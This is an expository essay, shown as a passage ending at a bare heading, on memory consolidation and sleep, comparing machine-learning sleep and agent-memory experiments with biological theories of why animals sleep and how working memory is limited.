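Copying everything from the fast store to the slow one can make a learner worse at predicting new cases. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, modelled the neocortex as a student and the hippocampus as the student's notebook. In a predictable world, more replay from the notebook kept improving the student's predictions. In a noisy world, replay helped up to a point, after which the student's predictions of new cases got worse even as it reproduced the notebook more accurately. For example,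 if a concert filled the car park one Tuesday, a slow store that absorbed every detail might expect it to be full every Tuesday. Sun and colleagues proposed that the brain consolidates a memory only when doing so helps with new cases, and that the rest stays in the hippocampus. On this account, the amount of replay a learner needs depends on how predictable its world is.

### A language model with a sleep phase

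Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) present the most literal machine version of the theory in *Language Models Need Sleep*. They compare an ordinary language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Nothing moves from the model's context window to its weights, so it loses what it has read when the session ends.

Their design puts several stores between these two extremes. A transformer's layers contain attention and blocks of ordinary weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Behrouz and colleagues instead chain together blocks that keep learning at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 steps of input and the next every 10,000. The fast block then changes ten times for each change in the slow one, and each change can overwrite something it has learned. To prevent this, the model consolidates the fast block's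 knowledge into the slow block before each of those ten updates.

Consolidation has three steps. First, the model computes the fast block's new weights without applying them. Second, it trains a student version of itself to behave like a teacher version. The teacher is the current model, which still has the knowledge that the update may overwrite. The student has the new fast weights and a small set of added weights in the slower block, and training adjusts only the added weights. Third, once the student behaves like the teacher, the model applies the update, switches on the added weights in the slower block and clears any earlier additions from the fast block to free their space. The update has to wait until training is finished because the teacher depends on the old weights.

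The additions are small. A full table of weights between two layers of 4,096 units has about 16.8 million entries. An addition of the kind Behrouz and colleagues use replaces it with two thin tables, 4,096 by 64 and 64 by 4,096, which together have about 524,000 entries, or 3 percent as many. The spare weights can be built into the model from the start and switched off until a sleep phase uses them, so their supply is finite. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem about memory still applies, and this design delays the point at which the learner runs out of room.

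Distillation trains one model to imitate another. Usually a large model teaches a small one, but here the student has more weights than its teacher. Since no outside text arrives during sleep, the two versions write their own. The student writes a passage, and the teacher's probabilities for each token show where the student went wrong. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way had the knowledge but used it poorly, so they added an exercise in which the student sees the start of a passage by the teacher and has to continue it. The student earns separate rewards for matching the meaning and the wording. If the passage continues for 20 tokens and the student's version needs five edits to match it, the wording reward is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

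In the second stage, called dreaming, the model reads some material and writes several training texts, or dreams, about it, while randomly chosen parts of the network switch on to mix in unrelated knowledge. It keeps the dreams that would change its weights most, plus a few at random. A separate copy of the model then trains on each dream, and the dream earns a reward only if that copy improves at the task. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the useful kinds of dream.

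### What the sleep experiments found

The clearest test of forgetting used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in the model's training data. When a model without sleep learned to translate both, one after the other, it performed much worse than when it learned each language alone. Versions with one, two and three consolidation stages did progressively better, and the three-stage version almost matched its single-language scores. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than the model without sleep on at least one of the languages.

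Behrouz and colleagues also trained Llama models with three and eight billion weights to sort text into categories that were introduced a few at a time. One data set had 150 kinds of customer request, and another had 77 kinds of banking query. The sleeping model had the highest accuracy on all three data sets. It beat elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It also beat Hope, a model with the same multi-speed blocks but no distillation.

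On BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through very long texts, the sleeping model stayed accurate up to ten million tokens. Two other small models did about as well up to about one million, then declined steeply. GPT-4, now a very old model, failed between 128,000 and 256,000. But the small models, including the sleeping model, had all trained on the benchmark's kind of task, and they did much worse without that training.

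In the test of factual learning, the models studied passages and then answered questions about them without access to the text. Behrouz and colleagues built their dreaming stage on SEAL, an earlier method that also has a model write its own training texts.

| Version | Accuracy after 1 passage (%) | Accuracy after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no passage | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreams | 33.4 | 32.0 |
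| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without random mixing | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Sleep without selecting dreams | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Sleep without dreams | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Removing the dreams eliminates 13.2 of the 17 points gained on single passages, while the full system beats SEAL by only two or three points. Apparently, a model benefits greatly from restating new facts in its own words before training on them, and this benefit has little to do with fast and slow stores.

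The lead over SEAL on abstract puzzles, 80 percent to 72.5 percent, comes from only three more successes. The test had eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so the scores correspond to 32 and 29 successes out of 40.

The added weights matter most to the argument about forgetting, since they are supposed to let the model learn new things without disturbing old knowledge. Behrouz and colleagues tested the effect of removing them only on mathematics, where an eight-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 competition fell from 79.2 to 78.2 percent. The original model scored 73.8 percent. These scores do not measure forgetting, so how much the added weights protect old knowledge remains untested. Another comparison better fits the 1995 theory, which holds that the slow store has to change slowly. Results on long documents got worse when the slowest block updated more often.

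### Whether the pause did any of the work

Behrouz and colleagues define the model's sleep phase as a period with little or no outside input, an idea they take from human sleep, but none of their experiments tests whether this pause helps. The models that did worse also lacked the distillation, the extra weights or the dreams. A proper test would give two learners the same data, consolidation procedure and total computation. One would stop taking input while it consolidated, and the other would consolidate in small steps between inputs. The existing results are evidence for consolidation, but they don't show whether it benefits from a pause.

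Pausing new input keeps the teacher from changing while the student learns to imitate it. A computer can get the same benefit without a pause, because the student can learn from a saved copy of the teacher's weights while the original keeps learning.

Other researchers have begun to separate the effect of extra processing from the effect of clearing the context. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), a model makes extra passes over recent text before the text is cleared from its context window. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) uses the same mechanism but examines whether the extra passes help a model adapt when nothing is cleared, which is a question about computation alone.

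### Anthropic's "dreaming"

Lin and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a simpler use for a model's idle time, called sleep-time compute. Between requests, the model processes the material it already has and prepares a summary for the next session. This method improves the text the model will read without changing its weights.

In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a feature related to this idea, called dreaming. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews the past sessions and stored notes of an agent (a language model that carries out tasks using tools), looks for patterns and rewrites the notes. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts dreaming, which can draw on many sessions and agents, with compaction, in which a model condenses one long conversation so that it can continue. According to Anthropic, completion rates rose about sixfold for agents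 at the legal AI company Harvey in the company's own tests, though the announcement gives no starting rate.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) followed in November with a series of experiments. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 recounts them in detail in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. During one run, Claude wrote that a building near Mt. Moon was on the east side of the mountain, when it was on the west, and then believed it had already crossed. With the wrong note in its folder, it fell down the same one-way slope three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached the next city.

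The researchers ran the dreaming process on that folder. Claude compared the notes with the record of the game, found the mistake and corrected it. Starting from the corrected notes, it went straight back to the mountain and got through. This is a single case, but it shows that replay can be used to correct errors in stored notes, a use that the theory of two stores does not emphasise. Claude had no reason to doubt the note when it wrote it. The error became visible only after later events, and finding it required the original record as well as the note.

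A second experiment used about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Agents spent up to 128 sessions turning the files into a wiki organised by topic. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and graded the answers against set criteria. Answers based only on the wiki met 13 percent of the criteria after two sessions and 48 percent after 128. Answers based on search over the original files alone met 53 percent. Search and the wiki together reached 61 percent and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

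So the consolidated version never replaced the originals, even after 128 sessions, and worked best as a guide to them. The eight-point advantage over search alone is modest for a test with 25 questions. The wiki helped more with questions about company mergers, over half of which required information from several documents. Claude scored 87 percent on the merger questions with the wiki and 73 percent with search alone.

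The wiki gave no clear gain in other tasks, including a legal task in which a search could usually find each required fact in a single file. In another, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 68 pages and 203 kilobytes. It had copied out the details at greater length and abstracted nothing, which is close to the failure Sun and colleagues warn against in their theory.

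In a third legal task, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared wiki table and overwrote each other's entries. This resembles interference in a neural network, so storing information as text outside the weights evidently does not prevent the problem. Briefs based on that wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts they needed. Coverage improved after Claude revised the instructions so that each contract had its own page with a single author. Separate pages protected old entries much as separate weights protect old skills.

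### Learning on the job

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models were less useful at work than their test scores suggested, because they could not learn on the job. People become valuable employees partly by noticing their own failures and making small improvements as they practise. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong, which would not teach anyone to play, however good the instructions were.

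Deployed models still do not normally update their weights from the work they do. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which Behrouz and a colleague published in October 2026, describes models in use as "largely static". An agent also loses what it has learned whenever a session closes, according to Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), the announcement of a workshop that showed developers how to add a lasting memory.

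The written instructions, however, have become much more effective than Patel's comparison suggests. Anthropic tested this with a series of questions about a database. Claude began each question in a new session, learned the right answer afterwards and could leave notes for later. 박정환 (2026) reports the average scores in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.655 without notes and 0.838 with them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 0.644 to 0.833. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the gain came entirely from the notes it had written while working.

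How much a model gains depends on how well it uses its notes. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6, an older model, saved guesses without testing them and, less than half the time, read its notes before answering. Telling it to read its notes and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. More recent models did both without prompting, and wrote down rules and how they had checked them. Forcing two of the stronger models to record only their failures removed most of the benefit.

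The same difference appeared in Pokémon. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, including one for every battle and every item it picked up, and had earned one of the game's badges. The much newer Fable 5 had nine files, a short summary page and four badges. Fable 5 is a far better model, so we can't tell from the badges how much the notes contributed. But the older model's notes clearly did harm, because the facts in them kept going out of date and it spent more and more time on its files. At one point it created six files and deleted nine in 17 steps without making any progress in the game.

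Outdated notes can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

Some practical skill can be written down. After seven failed attempts to catch one Pokémon, Fable 5 noted that a different rhythm of button presses had worked immediately. But notes probably can't hold everything a good employee learns. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that models given good notes gained another 7 to 20 percentage points in accuracy when the company trained them with reinforcement learning to use those notes. Engram works on AI memory, so it has an interest in the result. If the result holds more widely, it supports a weaker form of Patel's complaint, that deployed systems now learn on the job but mostly by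 writing things down, and so miss some of what changing their weights could give them.

### What consolidation requires

The case for machine sleep conflates three claims: that a learner must revisit old material, that this takes extra computation, and that the learner must stop working while doing so.

A learner can hardly avoid revisiting old knowledge if it stores new knowledge in the same weights and has no other record of which changes would do damage. Storing new knowledge separately, as Behrouz and colleagues partly do with their added weights, avoids the need to revisit but has the usual drawbacks of separation. Revisiting is therefore a design trade-off, although it is hard to escape for a learner with limited room.

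Processing something twice almost necessarily takes more computation than processing it once. In Behrouz and colleagues' tests, a step of their method took about four times as much work as a step of supervised fine-tuning, but fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. Work done in advance can also save work later. The Stainless files contain about 420 million tokens. If building the wiki had used as much computation as reading them all once, saving 20,000 tokens per question would offset that after 21,000 questions. A busy company might ask that many in a few months, but a single user never would.

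The third claim has the weakest support. The game-playing networks trained between moves, with no separate offline period, although a simulated game can be paused, unlike most real situations. People also consolidate some memories while awake, soon after learning, as Behrouz and colleagues note.

A machine could have to pause its work to consolidate new experience because it can't do both at once. Suppose each hour of experience takes half an hour to consolidate. A single machine can then work for 16 hours a day and must consolidate for the other eight. With two machines, one can work for all 24 hours without a pause while the other spends 12 of them consolidating. The amount of computation per hour of experience is the same in both cases.

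### Consolidation by a second copy

Engineers can copy a model's weights exactly, so one copy could consolidate while another serves users. AI companies already do this slowly, by training the next version of a model while the current one answers questions. Separating the two is even easier with an agent's notes. Anthropic lets developers review the changes that dreaming proposes before accepting them, and the agent could keep using the old notes until then. This arrangement suits the agents that Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes, which run indefinitely across many sessions.

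The sleep method of Behrouz and colleagues looks compatible with using a second copy. Its first step computes an update without applying it to the running model, which could in principle keep answering. Their dreaming stage already trains separate copies. They did not try this, however. If the working copy kept learning during consolidation, the new copy would lack whatever the working copy learned in that time, a problem their pause avoids.

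The new copy would then have to catch up on the experience recorded during consolidation. Suppose consolidation takes three hours and the new copy can process recorded experience four times as fast as new experience arrives. It would catch up in an hour, by processing the three-hour backlog and the hour of experience that arrived in the meantime. If it could process experience only as fast as it arrived, it would stay three hours behind. Conversations in progress would also need handling, because the vectors a transformer has stored for earlier tokens come from the old weights. Either the new copy would have to process that text again, or the old copy would have to finish those conversations first.

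A company can pay these hardware and engineering costs. A brain, however, has only one set of connections and cannot copy it, so it replays yesterday's experiences largely with the circuits it needs for today's. That could explain why replay is easier when little else is happening. But quiet rest would meet the same need, so replay alone does not explain why an animal spends hours each day unresponsive to its surroundings.

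## Why animals must sleep

To distinguish sleep from lying still, *Sleeping upside-down* (Abrams, Ohdera and colleagues, 2025) uses three criteria that biologists apply across the animal kingdom. A sleeping animal becomes quiet but can quickly return to activity, it responds to disturbances more slowly than usual, and it later makes up for lost sleep. The slow response is puzzling because it exposes the animal to predators. An animal that could consolidate its memories while watching for danger would be safer.

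*The Sentinel Sleep Theory* uses the danger of sleeping to argue that sleep is unavoidable. If a nervous system could go without sleep with little harm, animals with that ability would have a large advantage, so the ability should have evolved several times and spread. Nobody has found such animals, and the paper concludes that any organism with a nervous system has to sleep. This is a good reason to think that sleep does something valuable. But every nervous system on Earth is made of living cells with much the same chemistry, so we cannot tell from this argument whether the need for sleep comes from the cells or from the work they do.

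Animals may also have to sleep for an ecological reason. Day and night favour different bodies and behaviour, and *Sleep as Obligate Phenotypic Switching* (Freiberg, 2026) argues that an animal active through both would end up suited to neither. On this account, evolution favoured a forced switch into inactivity, and repair and memory processing later came to happen during the idle hours. Freiberg cites cavefish as evidence, since they live without day or night and have lost much of their sleep. If the theory is right, neither repair nor learning originally required an animal to lose contact with its surroundings. Both may require it now, and the theory can explain why losing sleep does harm only if some such dependence has developed.

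### Damage that builds up in cells

The most detailed cellular evidence comes from about two dozen neurons that put a fruit fly to sleep when they become active. *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep* (Sarnataro, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) links these neurons' role in sleep to their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Mitochondria pass electrons from food along a chain to oxygen to make ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. If a cell has plenty of food but uses little ATP, electrons back up in the chain. More of them then leak out early and form reactive oxygen species, which damage the fats in cell membranes.

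The sleep-control neurons are especially prone to this leak because arousal signals keep them quiet while the fly is awake and eating. After a night without sleep, their ATP was about 20% above its rested level. Products of the damaged fats react with a protein on one of the neurons' ion channels, which makes the neurons fire more readily and puts the fly to sleep.

Sarnataro and colleagues measured gene activity in 13,173 single cells from the brains of rested flies and flies that had missed a night's sleep, without initially looking for mitochondria. In the sleep-control neurons, the activity of 122 genes had changed, and almost all of the genes that had become more active encoded parts of the mitochondria's energy machinery. Two other groups of neurons did not show this pattern.

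The researchers then altered the supply of electrons and the demand for them. Proteins that made the neurons use electrons faster reduced sleep. When a light-driven pump powered ATP production, the neurons no longer needed the electrons from food, and the flies slept more. In earlier experiments, an enzyme from a sea squirt had safely removed the surplus electrons, which also relieved the pressure to sleep.

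These interventions provide strong evidence about what triggers sleep in flies, but weaker evidence about what sleep does. Sarnataro and colleagues suggest that the neurons give early warning of damage that threatens many other cells, and that sleep may be "an inescapable consequence of aerobic metabolism". If so, the need for sleep is a substrate artifact, because computers do not burn food with oxygen. In *The mitochondrial theory of sleep*, Pandi-Perumal, Paul and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to sleep in general but concede that much of the wider evidence is correlational.

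Mitochondrial damage may also explain why extreme sleep loss can kill. Quanta Magazine's *Why Sleep Deprivation Kills* (2020) reported experiments that traced the deaths to the gut rather than the brain. Reactive oxygen species built up in the guts of sleepless flies and mice, and sleepless flies given antioxidants lived about as long as rested ones. At least in flies, then, death from sleep loss has little to do with memory.

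DNA repair may be another reason animals must sleep. *Looking back*, a 2026 review of the origins of sleep, lists it among the processes that drive sleep pressure. In zebrafish, Zada and colleagues found that DNA breaks in neurons accumulate during waking and decline during sleep, and that a protein that detects these breaks also promotes sleep.

Cavefish show how flexible the need for sleep can be. Lloyd and colleagues found more signs of DNA damage in their brains and more oxidative stress in their guts than in surface fish of the same species, much as in sleep-deprived animals. Yet the cavefish showed no signs of faster ageing. When the researchers damaged the fishes' DNA with ultraviolet light, the surface fish slept more but the cavefish did not. Cavefish seem to have evolved to tolerate damage that makes other fish sleep more.

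Researchers disagree about whether sleep also clears waste from the brain. Maiken Nedergaard's group at the University of Rochester Medical Center discovered a system that moves fluid through the brain and carries waste away, and describes it as mainly active during sleep. In 2024, Nicholas Franks's group at Imperial College London followed fluorescent dye through the brains of mice and found that clearance slowed during sleep and anaesthesia. The two groups used different methods, and a tracer that spreads further into the brain does not necessarily leave it faster. If sleep does clear waste, that would be a biological reason to sleep, because the waste is a by-product of living cells.

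### Sleep without a brain

Abrams and colleagues studied *Cassiopea*, a jellyfish that lies upside down on the sea floor and pulses its bell to feed and exchange gases. It pulses more slowly at night. To test whether slow pulsing was sleep, the researchers put jellyfish in containers with mesh bottoms and suddenly lowered the containers, leaving the animals floating. Those that had been pulsing slowly took longer than the others to start swimming down. When the researchers repeated the drop within two minutes, both groups responded equally quickly, so the first drop had woken the slow pulsers.

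The jellyfish slept for about 70 percent of the night. Five-minute periods of light throughout the night kept them awake, and they slept much more the next day. Sleep deprivation also raised the activity of a gene for a receptor. When the researchers reduced that gene's activity, the jellyfish slept during the day. Similar receptors help regulate sleep in worms, flies and humans.

The jellyfish *Cassiopea* sleeps, but it has no brain, only small clusters of neurons around the edge of its bell. Sleep therefore cannot have begun as a way to move memories from a hippocampus to a neocortex. It could have begun with a need that all neurons share, such as repair or keeping their activity in balance, and later animals may have added other uses. *The new science of sleep* concludes that sleep now has many functions. Even if one of them has a biological origin, the others may not.

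### Connections that grow too strong

Neurons in the sleeping brain fire nearly as often as in waking and use almost as much energy, according to Scientific American's *New Hypothesis Explains Why We Sleep*. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli explain this activity with the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which they proposed more than two decades ago. They argue that learning strengthens connections between neurons during the day and that the brain weakens them again during sleep. Without this weakening, the connections would approach their maximum strength and leave no room for further learning.

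Connections can weaken without losing what they store. Suppose two connections each start the day at strength 10 and cannot exceed 20. By evening, one has risen to 16 and the other to 12. Scaling both down proportionally until they total 20 again leaves them at about 11.4 and 8.6. The first is still a third stronger, so the network keeps the difference it learned, and both have room to grow. The brain's process is probably more selective. NIH's *Researchers trigger sleep's restorative effect in parts of the awake brain* describes it as protecting important connections and pruning less necessary ones.

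This account offers a reason for the brain to disconnect from its surroundings. An awake brain mostly uses the circuits that suit its present situation, so it would judge its connections by whatever it was doing at the time. Sleep lets it activate a wider range of its memories. A computer, however, could do the same arithmetic without a break, shrinking every connection slightly after each new experience.

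### Keeping activity in balance

Another network account concerns how activity spreads. Suppose each active neuron sets off σ others on average. A burst that starts with one neuron then involves an average total of

$$1+\sigma+\sigma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\sigma}$$

neurons, as long as σ is below 1. If σ is 0.8, the average burst involves 5 neurons. At 0.9 it involves 10, and at 0.99 it involves 100. Above 1, activity can grow until something stops it. The boundary at σ = 1 is a simple example of criticality, where bursts, or "avalanches", come in all sizes. Many theorists think that a network processes information best near this boundary, because signals can travel far without setting off everything at once.

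*Sleep restores an optimal computational regime in cortical networks* (Xu et al., 2024) reports continuous recordings of neurons in the cortex of freely moving rats over 10 to 14 days. Waking experience gradually moved the cortex away from criticality, and sleep restored it. The cortex's distance from criticality was a better predictor of when the rats would sleep or wake than the size of their slow brain waves, the usual measure of sleep need. According to WashU, the researchers' university, avalanches of all sizes occurred after restful sleep but became smaller as the rats stayed awake. Keith Hengen, one of the researchers, describes both the problem and sleep's solution to it as "systems-level".

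*A New Hypothesis for Sleep* (Pearlmutter and Houghton, 2009) proposed that sleep keeps the brain from crossing criticality, the point beyond which neural activity becomes uncontrolled. Neurons must keep exciting each other to produce quick responses and lasting short-term memories, and a small change through learning could tip such a network past that point. The sleeping brain would therefore expose itself to varied inputs, check for erratic behaviour and adjust its connections to restore a margin of safety. This would explain why sleeping animals lose contact with the world, since they should not act on test signals.

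The rats' shrinking avalanches don't fit a simple version of this idea, or of synaptic homeostasis. If waking strengthens excitatory connections, one might expect larger avalanches. Inhibition may also grow, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody has yet combined them into one tested account. Models tuned to criticality also miss occasional reorganisations of activity across the brain, as Sederberg (2026) notes in *How the brain dances across critical boundaries*.

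Artificial networks can show whether runaway activity follows from learning itself. In 2020, Yijing Watkins and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, to process images without labels. The laboratory's *Artificial Brains May Need Sleep Too* reports that the networks became unstable after long periods of uninterrupted learning. The team tried several kinds of noise as a remedy, and waves of Gaussian noise worked best, making the networks stable again. The researchers compare these waves to the input neurons receive in slow-wave sleep.

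So the instability can arise without living cells. But ordinary deep networks also learn for long periods and do not need this treatment. Garrett Kenyon, a member of the team, explains that designers of ordinary networks can control overall activity with mathematical operations on the whole network. A common example is normalisation, which subtracts the average activity from each unit's activity and divides the result by the standard deviation. Activities of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If learning doubles the activities to 4, 8 and 12, normalisation gives the same three numbers, so the growth does not reach the next layer.

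Deep networks can still become unstable in training, but engineers usually prevent this by taking smaller steps or limiting each update, without stopping the flow of data. A biological neuron has direct access only to the signals that reach it. Brains can regulate their activity while awake, though perhaps not well enough to do without sleep. The Los Alamos result is therefore evidence only about learners that have to regulate themselves largely through local signals.

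### The Computational Necessity Hypothesis

*The Offline Optimum* makes a more general claim, the Computational Necessity Hypothesis, that any flexible brain must sleep. Such a brain is at risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new skill damages old ones, because its skills share connections. To repair the damage, the brain has to search for settings that suit the whole network. According to the hypothesis, it cannot do this while it is also processing sights and sounds and controlling movement.

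The early steps of the hypothesis are plausible, although it goes too far in calling the brain non-modular, since the brain has separate networks for language and formal reasoning. The main question is why the search must wait for sleep. As with replay, a second copy of the network could run the search while the first stayed in use. Only a learner that has a single copy and needs all of it to act would have to sleep.

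*Why the Brain Consolidates* (Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that offline replay has a different benefit, which is to simplify stored memories so that they generalise better. The same central question remains, because a second copy could also simplify memories.

Whether even a brain has to stop every circuit at once is an empirical question. If the strictest form of the hypothesis is right, an awake animal should not be able to get the benefits of sleep.

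### Sleep waves in awake mice

During deep sleep, neurons in the cortex switch between activity and silence together, up to four times a second. These ON and OFF periods produce the slow waves that electrodes on the scalp detect. The waves are larger after a long time awake and shrink during the night, so researchers measure the need for sleep by the strength of these waves, called slow-wave activity.

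Driessen, Squarcio and colleagues, including Tononi and Cirelli, produced this pattern in a small part of the cortex in awake mice (*Induction of cortical ON/OFF periods in awake mice fulfills sleep functions*, 2025; published in *Nature Neuroscience*, June 2026). They bred mice with neurons that respond to light. In one strain, light activated inhibitory neurons that silence their neighbours. In another, it silenced excitatory neurons directly. The researchers kept the mice awake for five hours by putting new objects in the cage. During the last half hour, they used pulses of light to create OFF periods on one side of the brain and compared that area with the matching area on the other side.

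| Test | Number of mice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OFF periods through inhibitory neurons | 10 | Less slow-wave activity on the treated side in later sleep |
| OFF periods by silencing excitatory neurons | 9 | Less slow-wave activity on the treated side in later sleep |
| Same light pulses in ordinary mice | 5 | No change |
| Steady silencing of excitatory neurons | 6 | No significant change |
| Steady activation of inhibitory neurons | 5 | No significant change |
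| Chemical markers of connection strength | 8 in each of three groups | Lower on the treated side in both light-sensitive strains, unchanged in ordinary mice |
| Memory for a floor texture | 9 slept, 13 stayed awake, 8 stayed awake with OFF periods | The last group did as well as the mice that slept |

In the first hour of deep sleep afterwards, the treated area behaved as if it had already had some sleep. Its slow waves were weaker than those on the other side, and its neurons fired less in sync. The two sides became equal again within a few hours, as the untreated side caught up.

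The steady silencing tests whether the neurons simply needed a rest. The rapid pulses delivered about 3,600 flashes in half an hour, for a total of just over seven minutes of light. In the steady condition, the light was repeatedly on for 20 seconds and off for 60, for a total of about seven and a half minutes. Both schedules reduced the neurons' overall firing by a similar amount, but only the rapid alternation reduced the need for sleep. Because a test of steady silencing in six mice could miss a small effect, Driessen and colleagues also gave five mice both treatments. The rapid alternation worked better in all five, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if the treatments were equally good.

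The chemical test ruled out another explanation because these mice had no chance to sleep before the researchers examined their brains. Their connections must therefore have weakened while they were awake. They weakened about as much as they do after natural sleep, as the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis predicts.

For the memory test, the mice spent 15 minutes in a box with the same texture across its floor. Some then slept, while others stayed awake for an hour, with or without OFF periods on both sides of the brain. A day later, half of the floor had a new texture. Mice that remember the old texture spend more time on the new one. The mice that stayed awake without OFF periods did worse than those that slept, but the mice that stayed awake with OFF periods did as well as the sleepers.

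These results refute the strictest form of the argument that sleep is necessary, because an animal can stay awake while part of its cortex gets several of the main benefits of sleep. Adrien Peyrache, an associate professor of neurology and neurosurgery at McGill University who was not involved in the study, said in *Making waves* (de Chassey, 2026) that the benefit is "not just a property of sleep, it's really a property of the dynamics".

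The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that each circuit has to interrupt its normal work from time to time, because the treated neurons fell silent with every pulse and could not have processed much then. The experiment also covered only small areas and one simple memory. Luis de Lecea, another outside scientist, told de Chassey that the method might not work in other parts of the cortex, and Peyrache noted that its effect on the whole brain's need for sleep is unknown. Driessen and colleagues think that general disconnection is probably necessary for memories that involve circuits across the brain. *The Offline Optimum* is about this kind of system-wide adjustment, so its central claim remains untested.

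### Sleeping with half a brain

The brain's sleep rhythms can also occur without sleeping behaviour in other animals. *When the brain sleeps but the animal is awake*, from the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, reports that the hormone melatonin switches on the characteristic sleep rhythm of Australian bearded dragons whether or not they behave as if asleep.

In fruit flies, by contrast, artificially replaying the brain's slow waves makes the animals sleep (Hasenhuetl, 2026, *The rhythms of sleep*). The waves come from sleep-control neurons on the left and right, which inhibit each other so that activity swings from side to side. They are much like the slow waves in a human cortex, although the fly's brain has a completely different layout and uses different chemical signals. Hasenhuetl thinks it more likely that flies and humans inherited a reason for sleeping from a common ancestor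 than that sleep requires slow waves in any brain. If so, flies and humans do not count as two independent solutions.

Some species use local sleep routinely. Bottlenose dolphins, beluga whales, mallard ducks and frigatebirds can sleep deeply with one half of the brain while the other half stays alert. A dolphin has to surface to breathe, and a frigatebird may be far out over the ocean, so complete unresponsiveness could kill them. These animals still need sleep, but the two halves of the brain take turns instead of sleeping at the same time.

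The loss of contact therefore looks like a trade-off. Suppose each half of a brain needs four hours of deep sleep. If both halves sleep together, the animal is helpless for four hours and can use its whole brain for the other 20. If they take turns, it is never helpless, but it can use only half its brain for eight hours a day. It also cannot reorganise memories that span both halves while neither half is busy. An animal with a safe burrow may do better with four hours of complete sleep, but a dolphin cannot risk being helpless for that long.

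## How many items a mind can hold at once

Even a rested person can keep only a few things in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, give or take two. They reach seven partly by repeating the items to themselves and by grouping them, so that 1, 9, 4, 5 becomes the year 1945. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made repeating and grouping difficult, and estimated the underlying limit at about four items.

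Studies of memory for pictures give a similar figure. In a typical experiment, people glance at several coloured squares, then try to recall the colour of one of them after the squares disappear. According to *Effective Visual Working Memory Capacity*, many such studies find an upper limit of three or four objects, although it varies with the person and the task. Memories of earlier displays explain little of the limit. *Visual Working Memory Capacity and Proactive Interference* (Hartshorne, 2008) found that they change the estimate by only about 15 percent, so someone who scores 3.5 might have a true capacity of about 4.

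### Slots, a shared resource or interference

Some psychologists think that working memory has three or four slots, each holding one object. Someone with four slots who sees eight coloured squares would remember four of the colours and guess the rest. Others think that people divide a single resource among all the objects, so each memory becomes less precise as objects are added. In a simple version of this theory, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of objects, so an error of 10 degrees on a colour wheel for one square becomes 20 degrees for four and about 28 for eight.

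The theories' predictions differ most when a display has many objects. If memory has slots, its precision should stop falling once they are full. Schneegans and Bays (2016), in *No fixed item limit in visuospatial working memory*, asked people to point to the remembered locations of up to eight objects. The participants' answers became steadily more variable as the number of objects rose from one to eight, and they took steadily longer to respond, even when they had identified the right object.

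The best evidence for slots came from a 2017 study by Adam and colleagues, in which people reported up to six items in any order. After the third or fourth report, their answers looked like pure guesses. *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory* (Oberauer, 2022) reports four similar experiments, two of them exact replications, that did not reproduce the result. Some volunteers seemed to guess, but others did not. Oberauer suggests that some people decide to guess on hard trials even though they remember a little.

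In 2017, Klaus Oberauer and Hsuan-Yu Lin proposed a third explanation, which is that memories interfere with each other during recall. In their model, memory links each colour to its location. Asking about one location brings back its colour, along with the colours from nearby locations and, more weakly, every other colour in the display. *A tutorial for estimating Bayesian hierarchical mixture models* covers a simpler, related model that researchers can fit to people's answers.

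As a rough illustration, suppose the right colour has a strength of 10, each other colour in the display has a strength of 1, and background noise adds 1 more. If people choose in proportion to strength, they are right 10/11 of the time (91 percent) with one square. Accuracy falls to 10/14 (71 percent) with four squares and 10/18 (56 percent) with eight, even though nothing in this example limits how many colours can be stored.

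Memory for words also fits this explanation. In *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, Oberauer showed people lists of two to eight words and asked which word had been in a certain position. With longer lists, people lost track of where each word belonged, but they were not much more likely to choose a word that had never been on the list. Oberauer concluded that the capacity limit comes from linking items to positions.

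The evidence against fixed slots is stronger than the evidence for either alternative, because a shared resource and interference both predict a gradual decline. But interference also explains why people so often recall the wrong item, for example by giving the colour of a neighbouring square.

### The binding problem

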